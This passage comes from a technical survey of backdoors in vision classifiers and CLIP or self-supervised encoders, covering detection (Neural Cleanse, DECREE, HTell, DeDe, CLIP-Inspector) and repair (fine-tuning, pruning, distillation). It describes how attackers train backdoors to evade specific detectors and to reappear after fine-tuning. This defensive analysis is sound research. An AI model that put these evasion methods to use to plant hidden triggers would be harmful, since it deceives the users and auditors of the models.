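and the defender removes the images with the highest scores. Suppose the traffic-sign firm has 100 pictures labelled "speed limit". Of these, 95 are genuine, with features near (0.5, 2, 0), and five are triggered stop signs with features near (2, 0.5, 1). The average lies 5% of the way from the genuine pictures to the poisoned ones. If little else varies, v points from one group to the other, and each poisoned picture is 19 times as far from the average as a genuine one. Its score is 19², or 361, times as high.

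The method fails when something else varies more. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups differ by Δ on average, the poison adds a variance of

ε·(1 − ε)·‖Δ‖²

along the line between them. In the example this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 5.5, or about 0.26. If the firm took some of its photographs at night, and the difference between night and day produces a larger variance, v points in that direction and the high scores go to night photographs. With only 0.5% of the class poisoned, the variance falls to 0.03. Both methods therefore assume that the poisoned images are numerous enough, and different enough, to stand out within their class. Adaptive-Patch, an attack that *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* includes in its tests, aims to break this assumption by keeping the features of triggered images close to those of clean ones.

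Self-supervised pretraining data has no labels, so a defender can't search it class by class. The ASSET method works without labels but requires a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean. It trains a model to have a low loss on the clean set and a high loss on the suspect set. The two aims cancel out for clean images, which both sets contain, and leave the poisoned images with a high loss.

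In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) tested ASSET on sets in which half the images contained triggers. ASSET detected 84.9% of BadEncoder's triggered images, with 4.0% false alarms. It detected only 30.0% of those from Carlini and Terzis's caption poisoning attack, with no false alarms. It detected 99.8% of those from the attack on CLIP by Liang and others, but also flagged 49.4% of the clean images. Hou and colleagues found the results unstable and reported those from the best training epoch, which a defender could not identify without labelled triggers.

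### The whole classifier

Neural Cleanse (2019) needs the classifier's weights and some clean images, but not the training set. It uses trigger inversion, a search for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign many images to one class. If the classifier has a backdoor, a small patch should be enough to get any image assigned to the target class, while every other class should require a much larger change.

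For each class t, the defender searches for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

average of ℓ(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·p)) + λ·‖m‖₁

The first part is low when the patched images receive the label t. The second part, the sum of the mask's values, is low when the patch is small. The constant λ balances the two. The defender then compares the mask sizes of all the classes:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

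MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes with mask sizes of 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10. The class with 20 pixels has an index of 80 / 14.8, or 5.4, so it is suspect. The class with 80 pixels has an index of only 1.3.

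This reasoning depends on a small trigger and one target class, or at most a few. A trigger that warps the image or faintly blends a pattern into it has no small mask to find. In an all-to-all backdoor, no class stands out as the target. False alarms are also possible because some clean classes are naturally easy to reach with a small pattern.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* includes Neural Cleanse in a comparison on 232 clean classifiers and 1,350 classifiers backdoored with many kinds of trigger.

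| Dataset | Detection rate | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 18.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 54.2% | 12.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 61.1% | 15.9% |

The paper gives an overall detection rate of 47.2%, which can't be right because it is lower than the rate on each of the four datasets. Weighting those rates by the number of models gives about 56%. According to the paper, Neural Cleanse did well against BadNets patches and failed against more complex triggers. It also took more than 24 hours for a vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet.

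A firm that trains a head on a downloaded encoder could run Neural Cleanse on the finished classifier. Jia and colleagues tried this with classifiers built on their BadEncoder encoders, and it failed to detect the backdoor. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using a picture of the digit 1 from SVHN as the reference image and training three classifiers on the same backdoored encoder.

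| Classifier's task | Includes the target class | Anomaly index | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Yes | 2.18 | Yes |
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | No | 1.23 | No |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | No | 1.49 | No |

Even with the target class present, Neural Cleanse's index was barely above the threshold. The method looks for small triggers, and BadEncoder's white square is large. But in another test with SVHN as the task, Neural Cleanse missed only one of the backdoored encoders, so its failure in Jia and colleagues' experiment may not be typical.

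The other two classifiers have no class for the digit 1, but the encoder still gives all triggered pictures similar features, so each classifier's head probably assigns most of those pictures to one class. Therefore, if Neural Cleanse finds no backdoor in one classifier, that is weak evidence that the encoder is clean.

### An encoder without a head

Feng and colleagues developed DECREE to test an encoder directly. An encoder without a head has no classes to try one by one, so DECREE instead uses the fact that attacks like BadEncoder train the encoder to give every triggered picture nearly the same features. In one backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between the features of different pictures was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, adding the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

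DECREE searches for the smallest patch that makes different pictures look alike to the encoder F:

minimise ‖m‖₁, with the average of s(F(x_i with the patch), F(x_j with the patch)) above 0.99

Here s is cosine similarity, and x_i and x_j are pictures from the defender's collection. DECREE then divides the size of the mask by the largest size possible for that encoder's input and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. The firm could use its own unlabelled photographs for this. In Feng and colleagues' tests, 50 pictures gave almost the same result as 1,000, and pictures from a dataset other than the pretraining data also worked.

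Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders, all ResNets, including CLIP's ResNet version. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. The three it missed were CLIP models with a text target. They suggest that several captions for the same class make the triggered pictures' features less alike. Each test took 15 to 20 seconds.

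The test set favours the method, though. For attacks with an image as the target, it includes only encoders whose backdoor had an ASR of at least 99%. The main tests also used a white square as the trigger. When Feng and colleagues changed its colour to green or purple, the average score rose from 0.037 to about 0.08, close to the threshold. Size mattered less: the score was only 0.049 even when the square covered 19% of the picture.

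DECREE gave CTRL, whose faint pattern covers the whole image, a score of about 0.23 and failed to detect it. It also missed an attack that poisoned the pretraining data and had an attack success rate below 10%. INACTIVE changes the whole image too, so its trigger is not the kind DECREE searches for. A large vision transformer such as DINOv3 would also be a new case for DECREE.

### The head alone

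Head random probing can check a head that a contractor supplies. It feeds random vectors directly into the head, without any images, to look for a class whose region has grown, like the speed-limit region in the earlier three-feature example.

Suppose a head has ten classes and the defender feeds it 1,000 random vectors. If the classes' regions are about the same size, each class gets about 100 vectors. A class that gets 600 has an unusually large region, so the defender would suspect that it is the backdoor's target.

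In the three-feature example, the method can detect a backdoor in the head but not one in the encoder. If each feature is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the clean head returns "speed limit" for half the vectors. The altered head, which also gives the third feature a weight of 2, returns it for 11/12 of them, or about 92%. If the adversary instead alters the encoder and leaves the head clean, the share stays at 50%.

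*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* calls its version HTell. HTell averages the probability that the head gives each class, because this worked better than counting vectors. For class c and N random vectors h_n,

r_c = (1/N)·Σ p_c(h_n)

HTell flags the model if the largest r_c exceeds a threshold. For one network design, it uses a related measure that gives more weight to high probabilities. The random vectors also have to suit the encoder's features. If these are never negative, HTell draws the vectors evenly between 0 and 1. If they can be positive or negative, it usually draws the vectors from a bell curve centred on zero.

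The main test covered 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models. HTell flagged the correct target class in 99.03% of the backdoored models and raised false alarms on nine of the clean ones (2.11%). It took about 13 milliseconds per model. It also detected 39 of 40 models in which an attack had flipped individual bits in the weights, and all 64 in a test of another weight-editing attack, with no false alarms in either test. These results are the best evidence for using HTell on a head from a contractor.

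The researchers chose the thresholds using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and a new architecture needs its own calibration. A class can be suspect with far less than 60%. For heads on self-supervised encoders, the threshold was 17.9% with ten classes and 8.1% with 43. The traffic-sign firm could train many clean heads on its stored feature vectors with little computation to see what is normal, but it would have to plant backdoors in other heads to measure the detection rate.

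An all-to-all backdoor does not enlarge any single region, and a clean-label backdoor may not either. To detect these backdoors, a variant of HTell compares a model's whole list of class averages with that of clean models. It detected 693 of 700 models with all-to-all backdoors and raised eight false alarms in 210 tests on clean models. For clean-label attacks, it detected 86 of 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged three of 30 clean models. The variant can detect a backdoor but cannot identify the target class.

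As the worked example suggests, HTell's detection rate was only 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs when the adversary trained a clean classifier, froze its head and planted the backdoor in the encoder. Probing one block earlier in the network raised these rates to 92.1% and 89.3%, but this requires access to part of the encoder.

One result seems to contradict this weakness. HTell flagged 119 of 120 classifiers whose heads had been trained on encoders backdoored with BadEncoder or DRUPE, a later attack that hides triggered features among clean ones. It flagged none of the 60 clean classifiers. It is not obvious why a head trained on clean images would give the target class more space. Planting the backdoor may have changed the encoder's features for clean images enough to affect every head trained on them. If the classifiers in each group shared an encoder, as the paper's description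 suggests, the threshold may also have separated two particular encoders rather than backdoored encoders from clean ones in general. A test with many independently trained encoders would settle this.

### Single images

A firm that can't tell whether its encoder is clean can still check each incoming image. DeDe, a method from Hou and colleagues, trains a decoder network to turn feature vectors back into images. If a triggered stop sign has the features of a speed-limit sign, the decoder should produce something closer to a speed-limit sign, which will differ from the input image.

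Feature vectors leave out much of a picture's detail, so the decoder also gets a few small pieces of the original. During training, DeDe typically hides 90% of each picture and adjusts the decoder to rebuild the whole. In use, it hides about 99%, which makes the decoder rely more on the features. The score is the reconstruction error

‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the incoming picture and x̂ the rebuilt one. DeDe's rule is to flag the picture if the error is more than 1.5 times the average during training. The defender needs unlabelled pictures to train the decoder, but up to 1% of them may be poisoned, and they can come from another dataset.

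*BackdoorIDS* needs no pictures other than the one it is checking. It divides that picture into 256 squares and covers them one after another in random order until three-quarters are covered. The encoder produces a feature vector at each step. The features of a clean picture usually change gradually. With a triggered picture, they barely change at first because the trigger dominates them, then jump when enough of the trigger is covered.

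To find the jump, BackdoorIDS multiplies the average distance between the first five feature vectors by a constant. It then groups all the vectors, using the result as the maximum distance between neighbours, and flags the picture if they form more than one group. A triggered picture has very similar early vectors, so this maximum is small and the later jump splits the vectors into separate groups.

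BackdoorIDS also retested DeDe. The table gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. Both studies trained DeDe's decoder on pictures from a different dataset.

| Attack | DeDe, original test | DeDe, retest | BackdoorIDS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadEncoder | 97.2%, 2.8% | 89.0%, 18.5% | 95.8%, 17.4% |
| DRUPE | 92.1%, 7.9% | 69.9%, 20.9% | 82.8%, 19.2% |
| Liang and others (CLIP transformer) | 72.1%, 27.9% | 55.1%, 28.0% | 95.8%, 25.8% |
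| BadVision (captioning model) | not tested | 7.0%, 29.7% | 97.0%, 23.8% |

DeDe did worse in every retest. Differences in datasets and encoders may explain part of the gap, and the choice of threshold may explain more. In Hou and colleagues' results, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate add up to almost exactly 100% for nearly every attack. This would happen if they had picked the threshold at which the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, but a defender can find that threshold only with pictures already known to be triggered or clean. DeDe probably failed on BadVision because the pictures in that test were complex scenes, which are harder for a decoder to rebuild.

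BackdoorIDS has the opposite problem. It has high detection rates but also flags roughly a fifth of clean pictures. In the DRUPE test, 5% of 12,630 traffic-sign pictures were triggered. BackdoorIDS flagged 523 of these and 2,138 clean pictures, so four out of five alarms were false. If only one picture in 10,000 carried a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 19% would produce about 1,900 false alarms for each triggered picture. A camera system in a car could not discard so many frames, but a service that checks a few uploaded documents by hand might cope.

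A larger constant in the grouping step lowers the false-alarm rate but makes BackdoorIDS miss more triggers. Some of these misses are harmless because the trigger doesn't activate the backdoor. In the DRUPE test, only 49% of the triggered pictures that BackdoorIDS missed activated the backdoor, compared with 90% of those it detected. The method works best when the trigger dominates the features until much of the picture is covered. A trigger that is just strong enough to change which of two classes the model picks might not produce a clear jump.

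### CLIP models

When a backdoor depends on a tuned prompt, as in Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP, the encoder contains no backdoor for DECREE to find. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the encoder and the tuned prompt together.

Their method is another form of trigger inversion, but it looks for a faint change to the whole picture instead of a small patch. For each candidate class c, it searches for a change δ that minimises

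−average of [score of c for x + δ − highest score of any other class for x + δ]

with no pixel value changed by more than 4 out of 255. The search uses about 1,000 unlabelled pictures that need not belong to any of the model's classes. Jindal and colleagues then try δ on other pictures. A target class should have a high ASR and a low loss, so its anomaly score is

S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c)

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which the class differs from the average class. The method rescales the scores in the same way and flags the model if any class's rescaled score is above 2.

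Jindal and colleagues tested 50 prompt-tuned models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. The attacks were BadCLIP, a blended trigger, WaNet's warp and a sparse, faint trigger. CLIP-Inspector judged 47 models correctly, missing two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. Neural Cleanse, adapted to the same models, did no better than guessing. It identified the target class in four backdoored models and wrongly flagged 140 other classes, which is consistent with its assumption that the trigger is a small patch.

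Ten clean models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the threshold of 2 may be too low. If the scores of 50 classes followed a bell curve, at least one would exceed 2 by chance in about two-thirds of clean models. The clean models in this test produced far fewer false alarms, so their scores must have been more even, but other models' scores may be less even. All three errors came from datasets whose classes are hard for CLIP to tell apart, such as aircraft models and textures. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold using models known to be clean or backdoored where possible.

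The method requires access to the weights, which a firm doesn't have if it uses CLIP through an online service. For this case, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) propose a defence called CLIPGuard in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*. It needs only the feature vectors that the service returns and the similarity of each picture to a list of captions.

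CLIPGuard divides a picture into a grid, covers one cell at a time and measures how far the feature vector moves. It then uses a segmentation program to outline the objects or patches in the most sensitive cells. For each outlined region, it fills the area with plausible background and computes

score = α·(change in the features) + β·(average fall in similarity to the top captions)

Here α and β are weights. Removing a trigger should change the features sharply and weaken the match with the adversary's caption, so if the score is above a threshold, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and passes the filled-in picture to CLIP.

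Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy poisoned 10% of the training images and tested a CLIP transformer. For four older kinds of attack, including patches and blends, the average attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 3.2% on STL-10 and from 98.1% to 4.2% on ten ImageNet classes. Results for three newer attacks were similar.

CLIPGuard's rates of finding real triggers and altering clean pictures are not reported. With the defense in place, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90.0% to 84.0% on STL-10 and from 58.3% to 54.7% on the ImageNet classes, presumably because it sometimes mistakes the object itself for a trigger and removes it. A sign that fills most of the picture, for example, can affect the picture's features as much as a trigger would.

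Two other points weaken the evidence. The poisoned model's accuracy before any defence was 58%, which is low for CLIP on ten fairly distinct classes, so the model may have been unusually poor. The method also assumes that the trigger occupies a limited region, yet it reduced the ASR of blended triggers, which cover the whole picture, to about 6%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not explain why filling in part of the picture is enough to stop these triggers.

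### Adversaries who know the test

An attacker can train a backdoored model to pass a particular detection test. Feng and colleagues tried this against DECREE by adding a training penalty when the encoder gave images with the trigger similar features. Each row below is an average over ten encoders.

| Weight of the penalty | DECREE's score (flagged below 0.1) | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.056 | 99.7% |
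| 0.5 | 0.084 | 93.6% |
| 1 | 0.140 | 69.9% |
| 2 | 0.276 | 31.0% |

The DECREE paper concluded that an adversary would find it hard to evade DECREE and keep a high attack success rate (ASR). DRUPE has since overturned this by mixing the features of triggered images with those of clean images, instead of only pushing the two apart. In Hou and colleagues' tests, DECREE failed to flag an encoder backdoored with DRUPE, although the ASR was still 96.3% after they trained the classifier on clean data.

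CLIP-Inspector did better in the one such test that Jindal and colleagues ran. They trained BadCLIP models to respond to the exact trigger but label images correctly when the trigger was slightly different, so that a search would be less likely to find it. This training lowered the average ASR from 98.5% to 64.4%, and CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably. A more capable adversary might find a better compromise between attack success and evasion, as DRUPE did against DECREE.

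Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient test. For certain kinds of model, this holds even when the defender can read every weight.

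## Does retraining or repair remove a backdoor?

Suppose the traffic-sign firm no longer trusts its classifier but has a few thousand clean, correctly labeled photographs. It can use them to train a new head on the frozen encoder, fine-tune the whole network, or apply a backdoor-repair method. In the flip condition, (w_t − w_c)·d > margin, the weights belong to the head and the encoder produces the shift d. Training a new head replaces the weights but leaves d unchanged. Fine-tuning and repair can change both, but not always enough to remove the backdoor.

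### Training a new head

In the earlier three-feature example, the altered head gave the third feature a weight of 2 in the speed-limit score. If the firm discards this head and trains a new one from scratch, the backdoor is gone. The third feature is zero in every clean photograph, so the new head never learns to use it.

A backdoor in the encoder survives retraining of the head. The altered encoder raised the second feature when the trigger was present, and any accurate head needs that feature to recognise speed-limit signs. A head trained only on clean photographs will therefore respond to the trigger too. This is why BadEncoder worked on heads that Jia and colleagues trained from scratch on clean images.

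The firm should start again instead of continuing to train the old head. For a linear head with the usual classification loss, each training step changes the weights of class c in proportion to

(p_c − y_c)·z

where p_c is the probability that the model gives class c, and y_c is 1 if the image belongs to c and 0 if it doesn't. If a feature is zero in z, its weight does not change. The firm could train the altered head on clean photographs for as long as it liked, and the weight of 2 would stay at 2. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would eventually remove the backdoor, but slowly.

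### Fine-tuning the whole network

Clean fine-tuning has a similar weakness in the encoder. No training image contains the trigger, so no training step directly penalises the encoder's response to it, and that response changes only as a side effect of learning the new task.

Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor. Jin and colleagues cite the example of the Latent Backdoor, which relies on the user freezing certain layers. Its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned all layers. Ji and colleagues' programmable trigger kept about half its former success rate.

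Whether retraining removes a backdoor also depends on the kind of trigger. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-50 classifiers on 1% of ImageNet's training images.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.1% | 0.7% | 76.5% | 52.5% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 100% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 68.1% |
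| Reflection | 97.7% | 92.3% | 75.7% | 66.8% |
| Blend | 99.9% | 99.9% | 76.0% | 68.4% |

Fine-tuning removed the patch and warp backdoors but had little or no effect on the other two. It also lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 24 percentage points, probably because the 1% of ImageNet used for fine-tuning has only about 13 images per class. A user with more data would presumably lose less accuracy, but the table contains no evidence that the blend backdoor would then stop working.

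### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues designed the Poison-then-Hide attack to target users who fine-tune the whole network. Before releasing the encoder, the adversary suppresses its response to the trigger. The response returns when the user fine-tunes on clean images.

The tests covered ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3). The users' tasks were to classify house numbers (SVHN), aerial photographs (RESISC, 45 classes, and UC Merced, 21 classes) and lymph-node images (Camelyon17). In the first set of tests, the adversary and the user had different images from the same dataset.

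| Encoder | User's task | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 7.24% | 54.10% | 97.37% |
| ResNet-50 | RESISC | 0.01% | 87.05% | 92.87% |
| CLIP | RESISC | 6.11% | 60.41% | 95.10% |
| ResNet-50 | Camelyon17 | 57.63% | 97.78% | 99.15% |
| CLIP | Camelyon17 | 12.90% | 73.30% | 99.27% |

The ASR before fine-tuning is hard to interpret because the released model could not yet do the user's task. With ResNet-50, its accuracy on RESISC was 2.09%, about what random guessing among 45 classes would give. The encoder could therefore still have been responding to the trigger even if the ASR was near zero. A linear probe on the released encoder would be a better test, but the main experiments don't include one.

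In a harder set of tests, the user's images came from a different source. For Camelyon17, Jin and colleagues tested the classifier on images from a hospital not in the user's training data. For UC Merced, the adversary had only RESISC images. The last column gives the best flip rate among the three other targeted attacks they tried.

| Encoder | User's task | Clean accuracy | ASR | Flip rate | Best flip rate of another attack |
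| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Camelyon17 | 87.95% | 91.94% | 71.81% | 63.26% |
| DINOv2 | Camelyon17 | 99.32% | 71.54% | 40.47% | 23.15% |
| ResNet-50 | UC Merced | 89.00% | 94.11% | 87.46% | 17.93% |
| CLIP | UC Merced | 92.27% | 61.04% | 48.91% | 0.62% |
| DINOv2 | UC Merced | 91.34% | 55.78% | 39.74% | 5.29% |

On Camelyon17 with ResNet-50, an older attack did nearly as well as the new one, and the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The new attack's advantage is much clearer on UC Merced. DINOv2 was more resistant than ResNet-50, but the trigger still changed about 40% of its predictions to the target class. This result is some of the most direct evidence that a backdoor in a large self-supervised encoder can survive full fine-tuning.

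The adversary finds the trigger by searching for a faint pattern that works on several fine-tuned models. Such a search could also find a universal perturbation that fools clean models, but Jin and colleagues do not report the flip rate for a classifier fine-tuned from a clean encoder, which would test for this. Another experiment suggests that the backdoor is real. When the user's data included clean, correctly labelled copies of all 919 images that the adversary had poisoned, the flip rate fell from 99.64% to zero. A universal perturbation would probably still have worked on some images.

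The adversary has to anticipate what kind of task the user will have and which class to target, and needs some labelled images of that task. In the aerial tests, the target was "parking lot", a class in both datasets. The adversary does not need many images. With 3,000 house-number images, the attack success rate was 55.29%, although the user fine-tuned on about 200 times as many.

An adversary who knows the user's classes can still fail if the user's images look different from those used to prepare the encoder. In one test, the adversary prepared an encoder with photographs of house numbers. The flip rate was 45.22% when the user also fine-tuned on house numbers, but 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, which have the same ten classes. Traffic signs look much the same in everyone's photographs, so an adversary could anticipate the firm's task fairly easily.

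Jin and colleagues also found that the backdoor tended to survive better when the encoder had learned the user's kind of task well during poisoning (correlation 0.54). They suggest that the backdoor is then harder to overwrite because the network uses the same features for it and the task. They do not claim to have shown how fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor.

Updating fewer weights may not remove the backdoor either. In a single run, the user trained 2.54% of the parameters with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 54.98%.

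### Repairs that look for the trigger's features

Some repair methods use clean images to find the parts of the network that the trigger activates. In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean images through the network, switches off the neurons that stay mostly inactive, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. This method suits backdoors like the one in the original BadNets street-sign network, where Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded only to the trigger.

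In the three-feature example, fine-pruning would switch off the third feature and so disable the altered head's backdoor. It would not stop the altered encoder's backdoor, because in that case the trigger acts through the second feature, which is active on every clean speed-limit sign.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate the trigger's shift d without knowing the trigger. For each class k, they compute the smallest shift s_k that would make the head assign every clean image to k:

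minimise ½·‖s_k‖², with (w_k − w_j)·(z_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

This is the flip condition without the biases and with s_k in place of d. In the altered head, w_c = (1, 0, 0) and w_t = (0, 1, 2), and the stop sign has the features (2, 0.5, 0). The smallest shift that makes the speed-limit score equal to the stop score is (−0.25, 0.25, 0.5), with length 0.61. Its largest entry is in the third feature, which the trigger uses. With the clean head, the smallest shift is (−0.75, 0.75, 0), with length 1.06.

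Planting a backdoor thus tends to bring the target class closer to the clean images of other classes. Iwahana and colleagues treat a class as the target if its shift is unusually short. They then fine-tune the network to minimise the average of

ℓ(y_i, head(z_i)) + β·ℓ(y_i, head(z_i + s_t))

The first part is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second part is low when the head still gives the correct label after the estimated shift, and the constant β balances the two. In the example, training the head to label the shifted stop sign "stop" reduces its weight on the third feature.

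The method found the correct target for all six attacks on each of three datasets, but the threshold needs adjusting between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the target's shift in backdoored models was at least 2.35 standard deviations shorter than average, while the shortest shift in a clean model was 1.48 below average, so a threshold of 2 separated them. On Tiny ImageNet, one class in a clean model was 2.45 below average, and Iwahana and colleagues used a threshold of 3.5.

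Feature Shift Tuning (FST), which Min and colleagues proposed in 2023, fine-tunes the network while pushing the head's weights away from their compromised values. It doesn't try to identify the target class. The encoder has to adapt its features to the new weights, which may break the match between the trigger's shift and the target class, and so reduce (w_t − w_c)·d in the flip condition. Changing the head's weights alone would not be enough against an attack like BadEncoder, because the trigger shifts an image's features to the target class's ordinary features, which an accurate head has to recognise.

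Iwahana and colleagues compared these methods on ResNet-18, giving the defender 5% of the training data. The table includes two other fine-tuning methods. FT-SAM favours weights that still work when changed slightly, and SAU trains the network to resist adversarial examples. Each figure is an average over six attacks.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR | Traffic signs, clean accuracy | Traffic signs, ASR |
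| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.73% | 99.71% | 94.23% | 98.95% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.48% | 19.57% | 94.83% | 65.36% |
| FST | 93.44% | 39.93% | 89.68% | 35.53% |
| FT-SAM | 92.86% | 2.02% | 94.57% | 34.09% |
| SAU | 89.96% | 1.14% | 92.85% | 0.09% |
| Feature reconstruction | 92.24% | 2.43% | 93.94% | 2.39% |

Feature reconstruction lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on traffic signs. The paper's claim that it is consistently superior to the other methods is overstated. On the paper's combined measure of attack success rate and accuracy, FT-SAM did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and SAU did slightly better on traffic signs.

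Some defenses also failed completely against particular attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced the ASR of WaNet's warp to 0.79% but left the BadNets patch at 100%. FST also left the patch at 100% on both datasets. Feature reconstruction performed worst on CIFAR-10 against the same patch, with an ASR of 10.88%.

A defense that works on one dataset may not work on another. SAU reduced the ASR of the BadNets patch to zero on traffic signs, but when Lee and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the patch still had an ASR of 99.5%. The defender in their test had only 1% of the training data, instead of 5%, which may explain some of the difference.

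These tests also differ from the firm's situation. Iwahana and colleagues trained the encoder and head together on poisoned data, so the backdoor affected both. If the firm has trained a new head on a backdoored encoder, the head's weights come from clean images, and the target's shift may not be unusually short.

### Distillation into a new network

A more drastic repair is distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to give the same outputs as the suspect network (the teacher) on clean images. A student that starts with random weights learns from the teacher only through its outputs on these images, so it normally doesn't learn the backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

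Lee and colleagues confirmed this for common triggers by distilling backdoored ResNet-50 classifiers into smaller ResNet-18 students using clean ImageNet images. With 1,000 classes, a trigger that has no effect has an attack success rate (ASR) of about 0.1%.

| Trigger | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR | Student's clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | not applicable | not applicable | 70.50% |
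| Patch (BadNets) | 99.11% | 0.11% | 70.97% |
| Blend | 99.89% | 0.10% | 70.37% |
| Reflection | 97.73% | 0.80% | 70.45% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 99.98% | 0.09% | 70.75% |

The blend backdoor, which had completely survived fine-tuning, disappeared after distillation. The students were about as accurate as one distilled from a teacher without a backdoor. They were less accurate than their teachers, as smaller networks would be anyway. The main drawbacks are the computation and clean data required, since these students trained for 100 passes through ImageNet.

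Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) is an option for users with little data. It fine-tunes the suspect network to match a cleaner teacher network's attention maps, which show where in the picture each layer responds most strongly. Such a teacher is hard to find. In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried the usual solution, fine-tuning a copy of the suspect encoder on a small clean dataset. The copy lost much of what the encoder had learned and kept the backdoor.

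Their own method, MIMIC, uses the suspect encoder as the teacher and a blank student. To decide which layers the student should imitate most closely, it estimates the mutual information between each layer's output X and the final features Z:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here H(X) measures the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Z) measures the uncertainty that remains after Z is known. In a backdoored ResNet-18, the estimate rose towards the last layers for clean images and stayed close to zero for triggered ones. MIMIC therefore gives the later layers more weight, then trains the student to match the teacher's features and attention maps on clean images.

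Han and colleagues also prove that the mutual information cannot fall from one layer to the next, but this explains little because, in a network without randomness, each layer's output fully determines the final features, so the exact value is the same for every layer. The rise they measured probably reflects how easily their estimator could recover the final features from each layer. The weighting may still be useful in practice. They report that MIMIC greatly reduced the ASR of two attacks on self-supervised encoders using less than 5% of the clean data, and did better than seven other methods.

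### Repairing Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against their own attack, with RESISC as the user's task. Three mainly detect backdoors. DECREE flagged none of the ten backdoored ResNet-50 models, five tested before fine-tuning and five after. Neural Cleanse flagged one, but the true target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. DeDe, which checks individual images, rejected 79% of the clean ones, and the trigger still worked on 96% of the triggered images it accepted.

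The table gives the results of the four repair methods. MARTINI reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. CLIP-Inspector, a detection method for CLIP models, can also use the trigger it finds to repair the model.

| Repair | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after more clean fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-pruning, before the user fine-tunes | 0.16% | 3.15% | 60.46% |
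| Fine-pruning, after the user fine-tunes | 20.13% | 61.69% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC, before the user fine-tunes | 3.80% | not reported | 47.49% |
| MIMIC, after the user fine-tunes | 2.89% | not reported | 25.06% |
| MARTINI | 99.85% | 61.97% | 81.50% |
| CLIP-Inspector (CLIP only) | 2.15% | 95.07% | not reported |

Pruning the fine-tuned model lowered its accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%. A user would naturally fine-tune again to recover the lost accuracy. Doing so brought accuracy back to 92.38% but more than doubled the attack success rate.

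MIMIC did better at first, but its effect also faded. The tests behind the figures above used a pruned copy of the suspect encoder as the clean reference. With a truly clean reference, the ASR after further fine-tuning was 19.93% for the released encoder and 6.70% for the fine-tuned model, but a user who had a clean encoder could use that one instead. Jin and colleagues may have underestimated MIMIC because they applied it differently from Han and colleagues, whose original method uses no reference encoder and trains a blank student.

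Only CLIP-Inspector worked well. It flagged all five CLIP models and reduced the ASR to 2.15%, about what a trigger with no effect would achieve with 45 classes, while accuracy stayed at 95%. Fine-pruning and MIMIC failed because the backdoor returned after more fine-tuning, and Jin and colleagues do not report whether this also happened with CLIP-Inspector. They also do not report how many clean CLIP models the method would have flagged in this setting.

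### Triggers that occur in clean data

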